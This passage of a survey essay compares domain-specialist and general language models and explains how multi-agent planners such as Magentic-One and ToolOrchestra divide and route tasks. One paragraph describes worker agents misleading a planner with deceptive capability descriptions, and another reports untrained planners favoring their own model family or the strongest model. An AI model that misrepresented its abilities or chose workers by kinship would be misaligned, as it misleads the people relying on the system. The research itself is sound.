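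Both comparisons involved models of different sizes and origins. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of medical training by comparing seven medical language models with the exact models they were built from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt tuned for the medical model can make its base model look worse than it is, and they counted small differences as ties. With three worked examples in each prompt, the medical models won 12.1 percent of comparisons, tied 49.8 percent and lost 38.2 percent. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), covers ten medical models. On questions about clinical notes, these won 26.7 percent of comparisons and lost 56.7 percent. Most of them were made by continued pretraining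 on public biomedical papers, some of which had probably already been in their base models' training data.

### Medicine in 2025 and 2026

Newer medical models do better against their bases. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. Their main measure is a win rate, which reflects how often a model beats the others. On tasks with checkable answers, they report these results for medical models and the generalists they came from:

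| Medical model | Base model | Base's win rate | Medical model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Two of these gains are uncertain. Another table in the same paper gives AntAngelMed and its base almost identical win rates of 0.489 and 0.487. Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model while its base is not, so part of its gain may come from learning to reason at length rather than from learning medicine. Even so, the overall results are more favorable than in 2024. One likely reason is that developers now add reinforcement learning and worked reasoning to the domain text.

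A specialist can beat its base model and still lose to the best generalists. On the checkable tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest win rate, 0.663, followed by four other generalists from large companies. On open-ended tasks, which other language models graded, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 came first and second with 0.639 and 0.624. Baichuan-M3 came third with 0.568, ahead of its base model at 0.516. This is the study's strongest result for a medical specialist, but Baichuan-M3 has 235 billion parameters, so it isn't the small expert that proponents have in mind.

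General models lead by more on other benchmarks. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), proprietary general models such as GPT-5.2 did best, followed by open general models and then specialized medical models. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma was the best medical model, with 81.7 percent on treatment planning and 87.1 percent on psychiatric knowledge, but several general models scored markedly higher on the benchmark.

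A specialized system beat general models most clearly in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), in which practicing US physicians compared answers to real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them. They rated OpenEvidence, a medical search and answer service, above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 for accuracy, usefulness, sourcing, ease of checking and completeness. The study notes that other researchers recently found the opposite on several clinical measures. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) also describes a 2025 comparison in which general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a similar service, on tests of clinical judgment.

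These findings may be compatible. OpenEvidence draws on medical literature and cites it, so a doctor who needs a sourced answer may prefer it even if a generalist works through exam cases better. Its success is evidence for a specialized product, but it does not show that training the weights on medicine made the difference, because a generalist with access to the same literature might do as well. The general models also answered without prompts tuned for each model, and the study acknowledges that such prompts could have improved the answers the physicians saw.

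### Law, finance, chemistry, code and engineering

In law, too, most comparisons are of products. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared three legal research services with ChatGPT. Their overall scores were all within a few percentage points of one another, and the legal services' main advantage was in citing authoritative sources. As with OpenEvidence, this is better evidence for the value of a good document collection than for the value of a specially trained model.

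Fin-R1 (2025), a 7-billion-parameter financial model, has since done well on ConvFinQA, a test with numerical answers where BloombergGPT had lost to GPT-4. Its developers trained it on about 60,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and then with reinforcement learning. They report a score of 85 percent, ahead of the much larger general models they tested, including DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 had the higher average across five financial tests, 78 to 75.

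The evidence for training specialist models is stronger in chemistry. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan et al., FutureHouse, 2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model made by training a general Mistral model with reinforcement learning on 640,730 problems of 375 types, many based on laboratory measurements. The paper reports that ether0 outperformed human experts and the leading general models of the time at designing molecules. These tasks use a compact notation for molecules that is rare in ordinary text, and software can check many of the answers. Such a model might propose a substitute additive for the battery maker in the earlier example, but it would not necessarily be better than a general model at explaining a test report to the patent lawyer.

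In programming, specialist models have largely lost their advantage over general ones. In 2021, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on code to make Codex, which solved 28.8 percent of a set of short programming problems, while GPT-3 solved none. Less than two years later, GPT-4, a general model, solved 67 percent of the same problems. Companies now train their general models heavily on code because so many customers want models that can code, so a separate coding expert has little to add.

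Narrow technical fields attract less of that investment. *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026) reports a test of 100 questions about technical standards for river and sediment control. A larger general model averaged 2.29 out of 3. Giving a larger model relevant facts from a knowledge graph raised the average to 2.62, and an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with adapters reached 2.92. The small model was also more than twice as fast as the one with the graph, mostly because its answers averaged 284 characters instead of 2,349. Looking up the facts accounted for about half the improvement, and fine-tuning for the rest.

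### Why AlphaFold is a different case

Belova and colleagues support their argument by citing scientific systems that outperformed generalists in narrow fields, including AlphaFold and AlphaGeometry. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and related sequences from other species. DeepMind designed its architecture for this problem and trained it on structures that biologists had determined by experiment. AlphaFold can't read a question in English or explain its answer. In a team it would serve as a tool, and a generalist could call it as easily as a planner that directs specialists could.

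Its success shows that a specially designed network can do things with protein data that a text model cannot. It doesn't show that a language model trained on biology papers will beat one trained on text on all subjects, since both would use the same kind of data and architecture.

AlphaGeometry is closer to the proposal because it contains a language model, which suggests additions to a geometry diagram in a formal notation. A separate program then deduces what follows from them. In July 2024, AlphaGeometry 2 and another specialized system, AlphaProof, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with proofs written in ordinary language. Google's model had additional training on mathematical solutions, so it was not purely general, but it didn't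 need a separate system for geometry.

### What predicts a win, and how long it lasts

Proponents of domain-expert models cite private data most often as their advantage, but the record is mixed. Bloomberg had one of the best private archives in finance, and its model still lost to a general one. Private data seems to help most when it contains facts that a general model has hardly seen and cannot look up. A company that can put the relevant document into the context window may not need to train a model on it, although the construction test suggests that training can still help.

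An unusual format is a more reliable sign that a specialist will beat a general model. Hospitals, for example, routinely link phrases in patients' records to the correct codes in a medical vocabulary. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* found that general models were less accurate at this than models made for the task and often invented codes. General reasoning skill helps little in recalling an arbitrary code. Molecular notation is another such format, and its answers can be checked automatically, so a developer can train a specialist on hundreds of thousands of problems without paying people to grade them.

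A tight budget also favors specialists, partly because they can answer with less text, which costs less even when both models have the same price per token. In one pair of sample answers from Dedhia and colleagues, QwQ-Med-3 reached the right answer with 1,047 tokens of reasoning, while its base model used 7,160 and got it wrong. Warner and colleagues found that Baichuan-M3 was noticeably cheaper to run than its base model because it used less text.

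Specialist models have often led generalists only briefly. Med-PaLM 2 held its record for about half a year, the Olympiad systems for a year and Codex for less than two years. Baichuan-M2 had no clear lead. Qwen3 30B, a generalist that was already available when Baichuan described its model, beats it by 0.559 to 0.552 on the checkable tasks in *Medmarks*, though Baichuan-M2 leads on the open-ended ones. A developer can apply the same domain training to the new generalist, as Baichuan did with its next model. But that model scored slightly below its base on the checkable tasks, so repeating the training doesn't guarantee a gain. A team with thousands of specialists would have to repeat this training and testing for each one whenever better base models appeared.

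### Do generalists reason deeply only in mathematics and code?

Belova and colleagues claim that current language models show "genuine reasoning depth only in domains like mathematics and coding". They attribute this to the rigorous abstractions those fields have, such as proofs and programming languages, and conclude that other fields need knowledge graphs to make up for the lack. If they are right, specialist models could outperform general ones in those other fields, and making general models larger would not be enough to catch up.

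Some of the 2026 evidence fits the claim. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse on the long-path questions in ICD-Bench, although that test has the weaknesses already described. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions in *Medmarks*, the 61 models averaged only about 24 percent. That average includes many small models, but even the large open ones reached only about 29 percent. These questions are also hard for specialized medical models, so the low scores don't show that specialization would solve the problem.

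The word "only" is hard to defend. General models lead most of the broad medical comparisons, which include diagnosis from incomplete information and simulated consultations as well as recall. *PsychiatryBench* reports that general models are better than the medical models at open-ended reasoning in psychiatry, a field with few formal rules. A general model could earn some of these scores by matching familiar patterns, but so could a specialist trained on paths through a graph.

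The pattern of their failures also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that general models lack knowledge of rare subjects. In *LiveMedBench*, models did best in common areas such as emergency medicine and worst in small fields such as dentistry and pediatric surgery. Dedhia and colleagues similarly found that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were competitive on common diseases but weaker on congenital abnormalities and disorders of the nervous system. If general models lacked the ability to reason about medicine, they should fail more evenly across fields. A developer could supply missing knowledge through a specialist, a search tool or better general training data. Mathematics and code do have an advantage, because their checkable answers make reinforcement learning easy, but so do parts of chemistry and finance.

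### What a specialist loses outside its domain

Specialization can unintentionally weaken a model's abilities. QwQ-Med-3 scored 2.9 percentage points lower than its base model on MedQA, a medical test, when each model answered once. Losses outside medicine are less well known because developers of medical models rarely test them on contracts or code. Adapters reduce the problem. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with adapters on code and mathematics kept more of their other abilities than fully fine-tuned models, but usually learned less of the new domain.

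When a specialist model works in a team, its most serious loss may be in following instructions. Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models, like small models in general, were more likely to give correct answers in the wrong format, so they wrote a more forgiving grading program to count those answers. A planner built to read a number from a particular field could reject or misread them. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026), which argues for specialists in medicine, pairs them with a generalist and a human clinician. The specialists then need only be precise in their narrow tasks, while the generalist supplies the broader abilities they lack.

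## How a planner splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results

Planners differ in detail, but most current ones follow roughly this loop:

```
split the goal into subtasks and note which depend on which
while subtasks remain and the budget lasts:
    ready = subtasks whose prerequisites are finished
    for each subtask in ready, in parallel:
        choose a worker
        write its instructions, including the results it needs
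        run the worker and check what it returns
        if the check fails: try again or choose another worker
    if the results call for it: revise the plan
combine the results into an answer
```

Ordinary software does the bookkeeping, such as recording which subtasks have finished.

### The battery decision, step by step

Suppose the battery maker asks its team whether to license the patent on the electrolyte additive. The planner reads the goal and the descriptions of its three workers, and writes this plan:

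| Subtask | Worker | Question | Needs results from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chemist | At what concentration should the company use the additive? | None |
| B | Lawyer | Which concentrations does the patent cover? | None |
| C | Analyst | How much would a license cost? | None |
| D | Lawyer | Would the product infringe the patent at the chemist's concentration? | A, B |
| E | Analyst | Should the company buy the license? | A, C, D |

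The lawyer can read the patent immediately but cannot answer question D until the chemist has named a concentration. Computer scientists call such a plan a directed acyclic graph. The subtasks are points, and the dependencies are arrows between them. No chain of arrows leads back to its start, because if A also needed the result of D, neither could begin.

Planners store more than the question for each subtask. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, also records the subtask's prerequisites, expected output, difficulty score from 0 to 10, priority and required specialization. The seven specializations are kinds of work, such as research, coding and analysis. The chemist's and the lawyer's questions could both count as research, so a team of domain experts would need a more specific list.

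Some systems check the plan before running it. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) tests whether the subtasks cover the whole task and whether any dependencies are circular, and revises the plan if it fails either test. The first test could catch a plan that omits the cost of the license.

The planner then assigns the subtasks and writes the instructions. The prompts in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) require each subtask to be something a single agent can carry out, so the planner has to split any question that needs both a chemist and a lawyer. Each instruction must also be complete in itself. For subtask D, the instruction might state that the company plans to use the additive at 3 percent and that the patent covers 2 to 5 percent, then ask for a yes or no with the relevant patent claim. The lawyer may never learn a fact that the planner leaves out.

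A, B and C need no earlier results, so they can run at the same time. If they take 10, 6 and 4 minutes, and D and E take 5 minutes each, one worker would need 30 minutes. The team needs 20, because D must wait for A and E must wait for D. Adding workers would not reduce this, since the longest chain of dependencies sets the minimum time. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026) describes a supervisor that repeatedly picks the subtasks whose prerequisites are complete. It gives each worker only the subtask's specification and the results that subtask depends on, which keeps unrelated material out of the worker's context window.

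The chemist recommends 3 percent, and the lawyer mentions that 1.5 percent might fall outside the patent. If the planner carried on, the lawyer would find in D that the product infringes, and the recommendation in E would probably be to take the license. A good planner would instead add a subtask asking the chemist how well the additive works at 1.5 percent, then ask the lawyer question D again for that concentration. If the chemist found that the additive does nothing at 1.5 percent, the planner could drop the second question to the lawyer.

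*HTN-Orchestrate* replans in this way, using the results of finished subtasks to decide how to divide later ones. If the findings suggest that the current plan has no solution, it settles or stops the remaining work, summarizes the evidence so far and makes a new plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* lets a user select part of a plan for revision while the rest stays fixed. When a step fails in the engineering system of *A Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Dimensional Reduced-Order Model Planning* (2026), the planner decides from the type of failure whether to retry, accept a reduced version of the step or change strategy.

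To combine the results, the planner has to work out which findings still matter. If the additive works nearly as well at 1.5 percent and the lawyer confirms that this avoids the patent, the analyst's estimate of the license cost no longer affects the decision. A summary that gave all the reports equal space would hide this.

### HuggingGPT and Magentic-One

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, introduced an early version of this pattern, with ChatGPT as the planner. The workers were models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The system had four stages:

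1. Plan: ChatGPT wrote a list of subtasks, each with a type, a number, its inputs and the numbers of the subtasks it depended on.
2. Select: software found models of the right type and ranked them by number of downloads, and ChatGPT chose one from the descriptions of the most popular.
3. Execute: the chosen models ran, in parallel where possible.
4. Respond: ChatGPT wrote an answer from their results.

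One example request was for a picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as a figure in another image. The plan was to run a pose-detection model and then an image generator. The second subtask contained a placeholder for the detected pose, which the software filled in after the first model had run.

These workers specialized in operations such as detecting objects or generating speech, not in fields such as chemistry or law. The process also never returned to planning after its four stages began, so an unexpected finding like the 1.5 percent option could not have changed the plan.

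The plans were often wrong. With GPT-3.5 as the planner, human judges rated 78 percent of plans for 130 requests as rational, and the system resolved 63 percent of the requests. On 46 complex requests for which experts had written plans, GPT-4 planned 41 percent of the sequential tasks and 58 percent of the tasks with branching dependencies correctly. GPT-3.5 planned about 20 percent of each type correctly.

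*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), which describes a Microsoft system, added replanning and a written record. The system's planner keeps two documents, called ledgers. The task ledger lists known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses, followed by a plan. Keeping guesses apart from facts makes workers less likely to treat a guess as established. In the battery case, "the patent covers 2 to 5 percent" would be a fact once the lawyer had read the patent, while "the additive probably needs at least 2 percent to work" would remain a guess until the chemist had tested it.

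Before every step, the planner fills in the progress ledger by answering five questions: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next and what instruction that agent should receive. A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. When the count exceeds two, the planner analyzes what went wrong, updates the facts and the plan, and restarts the workers with cleared contexts.

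Magentic-One's workers were role agents for browsing the web, reading files and writing code, plus a terminal that ran the code without a language model. The best version answered 38 percent of the test questions in GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, while people answered 92 percent. Performance fell by 31 percent when Fourney and colleagues replaced the planner with one that only chose the next speaker. This removed the ledgers, the plan, the explicit instructions and the check for loops, so the result shows the value of the whole planner, not of the ledgers alone. When they instead removed the agents for writing and running code, the file-reading agent sometimes read a program and predicted its output. A generalist in a narrow role can improvise like this, but a narrowly trained specialist might not be able to.

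Microsoft later moved Magentic-One into its AutoGen library and deprecated the original code. Products have since adopted this pattern. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among those whose main agent can start sub-agents through a tool call. Each sub-agent has its own context window, prompt and limited set of tools, and returns a short summary. The main agent can also do all the work itself, so it now has to decide whether to delegate.

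### Planning everything beforehand or deciding step by step

HuggingGPT made its whole plan first, whereas Magentic-One used its plan as a hint and chose each step after getting the previous result. Planning everything first takes fewer calls to the planner and lets people inspect the plan before any step runs. The plan can include branches, such as "if the additive works at 1.5 percent, ask the lawyer about that concentration", but only for possibilities the planner anticipated.

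*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared planning a whole workflow in advance with choosing one step at a time. The test covered 650 business procedures, each with several sets of inputs, for a total of 3,220 cases, and involved 64 software tools, including Slack and Salesforce. In the first condition, a model wrote a complete workflow with all its branches, loops and tool arguments before seeing the actual inputs, and software then ran it without calling the model again. In the second, the model saw the inputs, made one tool call at a time and read each result before making the next call. A single generalist model did all the planning in both conditions, without a team of experts.

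The main measure, orchestration accuracy, is the average of two scores. The first measures how closely a run follows the prescribed procedure, and the second measures whether it makes the right changes to records and no others.

| Model | Complete plan | Step by step | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1% | 50.8% | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 50.1% | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 63.5% | 17.1 |
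| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 51.8% | 66.9% | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 59.9% | 68.4% | 8.5 |

Every model was more accurate when deciding step by step than with a complete plan. Liu and colleagues emphasize that this gap is about 79 percent smaller for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But on their stricter measure, which counts a case as correct only if both the changes and the final output are right, the same Claude model still scored 23 points lower with complete plans (32.3 percent) than step by step (55.3 percent). Across 31 models, the gap in orchestration accuracy grew with task length, from 26 points for procedures with one or two tool calls to 38 points for those with six or more.

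Complete plans save a great deal of computing when a company repeats the same procedure. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning needed 650 calls to write all the workflows, compared with 11,964 to work through every case step by step. But each workflow took about 1,400 tokens to write, compared with about 400 output tokens to handle one case step by step. For a one-time decision, such as the battery license, a complete plan would therefore take more output tokens, although the planner would reread its input less often.

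Liu and colleagues also gave eight models a report of how their workflows had run and asked them to revise the whole plan, over three rounds. Orchestration accuracy rose by an average of 6.18 percentage points, and by almost as much, 6.13 points, on inputs that the models had received no feedback about. In the three models they analyzed most closely, about 93 percent of the gain came from repairing invalid workflows. Most of these workflows had errors that software can detect without running the plan, such as a missing argument or a wrong reference to an earlier result. Repairing them is useful, but it is easier than recognizing that the lawyer's remark calls for a new experiment.

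Training helped more. Liu and colleagues trained five models to imitate correct workflows for 3,000 other procedures, then applied reinforcement learning. Orchestration accuracy rose by an average of 10.3 points with supervised training alone, and by 12.18 points when counting the better of the two versions of each model. The larger figure is slightly optimistic because the better version was chosen by its score on the test. The best trained model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved from 28.6 to 42.0 percent, still below the 53.3 percent it had reached step by step without this training. The training and test procedures came from the same automation platform, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of work.

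These tasks suit complete plans because someone has already established the correct procedure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is often impossible to specify a full workflow in advance for open-ended work. For the battery maker, it seems safer to start with a short plan and revise it after each important result.

### How well current models plan

Earlier researchers often concluded that language models could not plan reliably. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested this claim on 360 new puzzles and logistics tasks, such as delivering packages by truck. Each task description listed the starting situation, the goal and every permitted action with its exact effects. The models worked without tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

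Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner, a conventional search program that won a 2023 competition, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5's total fell to 152. The language models used far more computing power than the search programs and could not guarantee that a plan was valid.

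This is strong evidence that a single generalist model can now keep track of long chains of dependent steps. It is weaker evidence about dividing work among experts, because nobody gives the battery maker's planner a complete list of possible actions, and no program can check whether its plan is right.

Ding and colleagues tested delegation more directly, using 166 office tasks. They marked 89 in which the main agent should use sub-agents and 77 that it could do efficiently alone. Each sub-agent was given a role but ran the same model as the planner. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated part of the work in 93.5 percent of the tasks that did not require it, while Kimi K3 failed to delegate in about half of the tasks that required it. Ding and colleagues also scored each model's choice of sub-agents against an ideal plan, penalizing both missing and unnecessary ones. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 51.1 percent.

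A model with a low score can still get good results. Kimi K3 scored only 34.1 percent, but on the tasks it delegated, it was the only model to improve on a single agent in success rate, speed and cost. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the ideal plan, its score rose to 92.5 percent. It was somewhat faster than a single agent, but it succeeded about as often and cost roughly three times as much. The ideal plans were designed for parallel work and short contexts, so following them would not necessarily make the answers more accurate.

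Requiring a plan at the start did not solve the problem either. With this rule, DeepSeek V4 Flash used general-purpose sub-agents in 61 percent of the tasks that did not need them, up from 9 percent without it, although the model also missed far fewer of the tasks where help was appropriate.

### How a planner learns what its workers can do

Most planners rely on a short written description of each worker. Magentic-One's planner uses these descriptions to write its plan, which makes it easy to add a worker without retraining anything. The wording can have a large effect on when a planner delegates. Ding and colleagues replaced two general sub-agents, an explorer and a coder, with six that had titles such as "Financial-Market-Analyst" and matching prompts and tools. The same underlying model then delegated in 57 percent of the tasks that did not need it, up from 9 percent, and failed to delegate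 in 17 percent of the tasks that did, down from 53 percent.

A planner usually has only the description to go on when it has not used a worker before, so a wrong description misleads it. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026) explains that descriptions can influence how the planner divides the task, which worker it chooses and how it writes the instructions. If the chemist's description claimed expertise in "battery materials and related patents", the planner might give the chemist question D and never consult the lawyer. The chemist would probably return a confident answer, so the mistake might go unnoticed. The risk is greater when a team includes agents from many suppliers, because each supplier has a reason to describe its own product favourably.

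Track records provide some protection. HuggingGPT used download counts, which are a crude track record because they measure popularity and are weak evidence of how well a model performs on a particular request. A planner could instead record how often each worker's results passed a check on each type of subtask. Such a record takes time to build up, and a new specialist starts without one.

Trial runs can show early which model suits each part of a task. *Coalitions of Large Language Models Increase the Robustness of AI Agents* (Mangal, Pyzer-Knapp and colleagues, 2024) tested five open models on the separate stages of using online services, without training them specially for those stages. Flan UL2 was the worst at choosing the right services, with 30 percent correct, but the best at extracting relevant facts from long replies, with 70 percent, which a general description of the model would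 not have revealed. A system that used Mistral to choose services, Mixtral to fill in the details of each request and Flan UL2 to extract facts completed 58.6 percent of 114 tasks correctly, compared with 53.5 percent for Mistral alone and 54.3 percent for Mixtral alone. The tasks needed only 1.25 tools on average, so they involved little planning.

Testing 10,000 specialists on 100 questions each would take a million calls, and the developer would have to repeat the tests whenever a model changed. The questions also have to resemble the subtasks the planner will assign. A chemist model that does well on textbook problems may still be unable to judge whether an additive works at 1.5 percent.

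## How planners are trained to choose among models

Most of the planners described so far rely on a prompt and written descriptions of their workers. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained planners by having them direct a pool of models on thousands of tasks and rewarding choices that led to correct answers. A router makes the simplest of these choices, picking a model to answer each query.

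### When a router is worth having

Suppose each specialist is right 95 percent of the time in its own domain and 50 percent outside it, while a generalist is right 88 percent of the time on everything. If the router picks the correct specialist with probability p, the system's accuracy is 95p + 50(1 − p) percent. This exceeds the generalist's 88 percent only when p is above 38/45, or about 84 percent. A perfect router would add 7 points, but one that is right 70 percent of the time would reduce accuracy to 81.5 percent.

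To match a generalist's accuracy, the router must choose the right specialist with probability p of at least (g − o) / (s − o), where g is the generalist's accuracy, s is the specialist's accuracy in its domain and o is its accuracy outside it. If a new generalist reaches 92 percent, the router has to be right at least 93 percent of the time.

The router can avoid much of this risk if the generalist is also in the pool. Suppose it identifies the domain with 99 percent confidence for half the queries and 70 percent for the rest. Sending every query to a specialist gives 88 percent, no better than the generalist alone. Sending the less certain half to the generalist gives 91 percent. A sensible pool therefore includes a strong generalist, but this makes it harder to tell whether a good result is due to the specialists.

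Simonds, Kurniawan and Lau (2024) built *MoDEM*, an early router to domain specialists. A small text classifier reads the prompt and sends it to a model tuned for a field such as health, mathematics or science. They reported that the system clearly outperformed general models of comparable size. That result does not show how it would compare with a much larger general model.

### ToolOrchestra

In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), Su, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong trained a planner with 8 billion parameters, starting from the general model Qwen3-8B. The planner can take up to 50 turns, and its tools include web search, a Python interpreter and other language models.

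The pool for the main tests contained four generalists (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B) and three specialists (two Qwen2.5-Math models and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B). Su and colleagues also count GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini as "specialized" when a prompt tells them to write code, but in that use they are role agents. Another language model described each worker for the planner after examining the worker's attempts at ten training tasks. The description of Qwen3-32B, for example, lists mathematics as a strength and mistakes in exact chemical names as a weakness.

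The reward combines correctness, cost, speed and the user's preferences. For each attempt at a task, software records the number of calls to each tool, whether the answer was right, the cost in dollars and the time taken, with cost and time as negative numbers. It rescales each item so that the lowest value among the attempts becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The user's preferences are a list of weights between 0 and 1, one for each item. With M for the rescaled record and P for the weights:

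- reward = M · P (each item times its weight, added up) if the answer is correct
- reward = 0 if the answer is wrong

One sample user works with confidential data on a company server and wants to avoid outside services. That user's weights are 1 for local search and for each of two open models that can run on the server, and 0 for everything else.

Suppose the weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for cost, and the planner makes three attempts. The first is correct and costs 5 cents, the second is correct and costs 25 cents, and the third is wrong and costs 5 cents. Their rewards are 1.5, 1 and 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives about 1.1, 0.3 and −1.3. Training makes the first attempt much more likely, the second slightly more likely and the third less likely. Su and colleagues skipped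 groups whose rewards were nearly identical because the planner learns little from them.

Su and colleagues trained the planner on an existing collection of reasoning questions and on 4,063 synthetic tasks in ten domains, including travel, medicine and finance. For each domain, a language model generated a database, tools to operate on it, and tasks with a correct sequence of actions. Another model made the tasks harder. The researchers discarded a task if its official solution caused an error, if language models failed it eight times in a row, or if it required no action. During training, they varied the available tools and their prices so that the planner would not depend on one set.

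The main tests were Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult academic questions), FRAMES (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles) and τ²-Bench (customer service conversations that require tools). The costs and times below are averages for the first two.

| Planner or agent | Other models available | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
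| Qwen3-8B, untrained | No | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3¢ | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Yes | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6¢ | 18.3 |
| Trained planner | Yes | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2¢ | 8.2 |
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2¢ | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8¢ | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5¢ | 25.6 |

They all had basic tools such as search and a code interpreter. The trained planner beat GPT-5 working alone by 2 to 2.5 percentage points at less than a third of the cost. But OpenAI reports a score of 84.2 percent for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, which would put it 4 points ahead of the trained planner. Su and colleagues could not reproduce that score.

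Access to other models raised Qwen3-8B's score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.9 points before any training. Training added another 6.5 points, so about 80 percent of the improvement came from calling stronger models. The clearer benefit of training was a two-thirds reduction in cost.

### What untrained planners choose

GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 35.1 to 21.2 percent when other models were added to the pool it could call. GPT-5 called the weaker GPT-5-mini an average of 5.6 times per task and another copy of itself 2.7 times. In a separate trial on 300 questions, Su and colleagues told the planners to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini in 98 percent of its calls to models, while Qwen3-8B chose GPT-5 in 73 percent. The researchers conclude that untrained planners tend to overuse either models from their own family or the strongest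 model available.

The evidence that planners favor relatives, meaning models from their own family, is weak. GPT-5-mini was cheap and capable, so a planner told to save money had reason to choose it anyway. Qwen3-8B mostly called GPT-5 instead of its relative in the pool, Qwen3-32B. Claude Opus 4.1 had no relatives in the main pool and called GPT-5 more than six times per task. The evidence that planners tend to call the strongest model is stronger, because several of them did so.

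The trained planner spread its calls more evenly. It used GPT-5 an average of 1.6 times per task, GPT-5-mini 1.7 times and Qwen3-32B 1.3 times. It called the coding model only 0.2 times per task, the smaller mathematics model 0.1 times and the larger one almost never, so these three specialists together received about 6 percent of its calls to language models. Such low use is surprising for Humanity's Last Exam, which contains a lot of mathematics, but the specialists were older models, and GPT-5 was probably better than any of them even in their own fields.

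Su and colleagues also tested the trained planner with a pool of models that it had not seen in training and that excluded GPT-5. The new workers included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and two mathematics specialists. The planner still did better than all the untrained planners they tested with that pool, but its scores fell to 22.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, 73.8 on FRAMES and 48.8 on τ²-Bench. GPT-5 scored higher on all three with basic tools and no other models. The planner could use unfamiliar workers sensibly by reading their descriptions, but it couldn't make up for the loss of GPT-5, the best worker. Because the whole pool changed at once, the result doesn't show how much each worker contributed.

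### TRINITY, a planner that writes nothing

Researchers at Sakana AI, a Japanese company, trained a much smaller planner. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRINITY*, used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and trained fewer than 20,000 numbers in it. The planner reads the question and everything the workers have written so far. Software ignores any text it generates and takes only its hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers that the network computes for a token near the end. An added layer multiplies this list by a matrix to produce ten scores, seven for the models in the pool and three for the roles the chosen model can take:

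- A thinker plans the solution or criticizes the work so far.
- A solver does the next part of the work, such as a calculation or a program.
- A verifier accepts the answer or asks for a revision.

The process ends when a verifier accepts the answer, or after five turns. The planner doesn't write instructions, and if a task needs dividing, the model in the thinker role does it instead of the planner.

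Xu and colleagues trained the planner with an evolution strategy, which needs only the final result of each run:

1. Make about 32 variants of the planner by adding small random changes to the trainable numbers.
2. Run the whole team 16 times with each variant and average the results.
3. Blend the best variants into a new planner, giving more weight to those that scored higher.
4. Adjust the size of the random changes for each number, then repeat.

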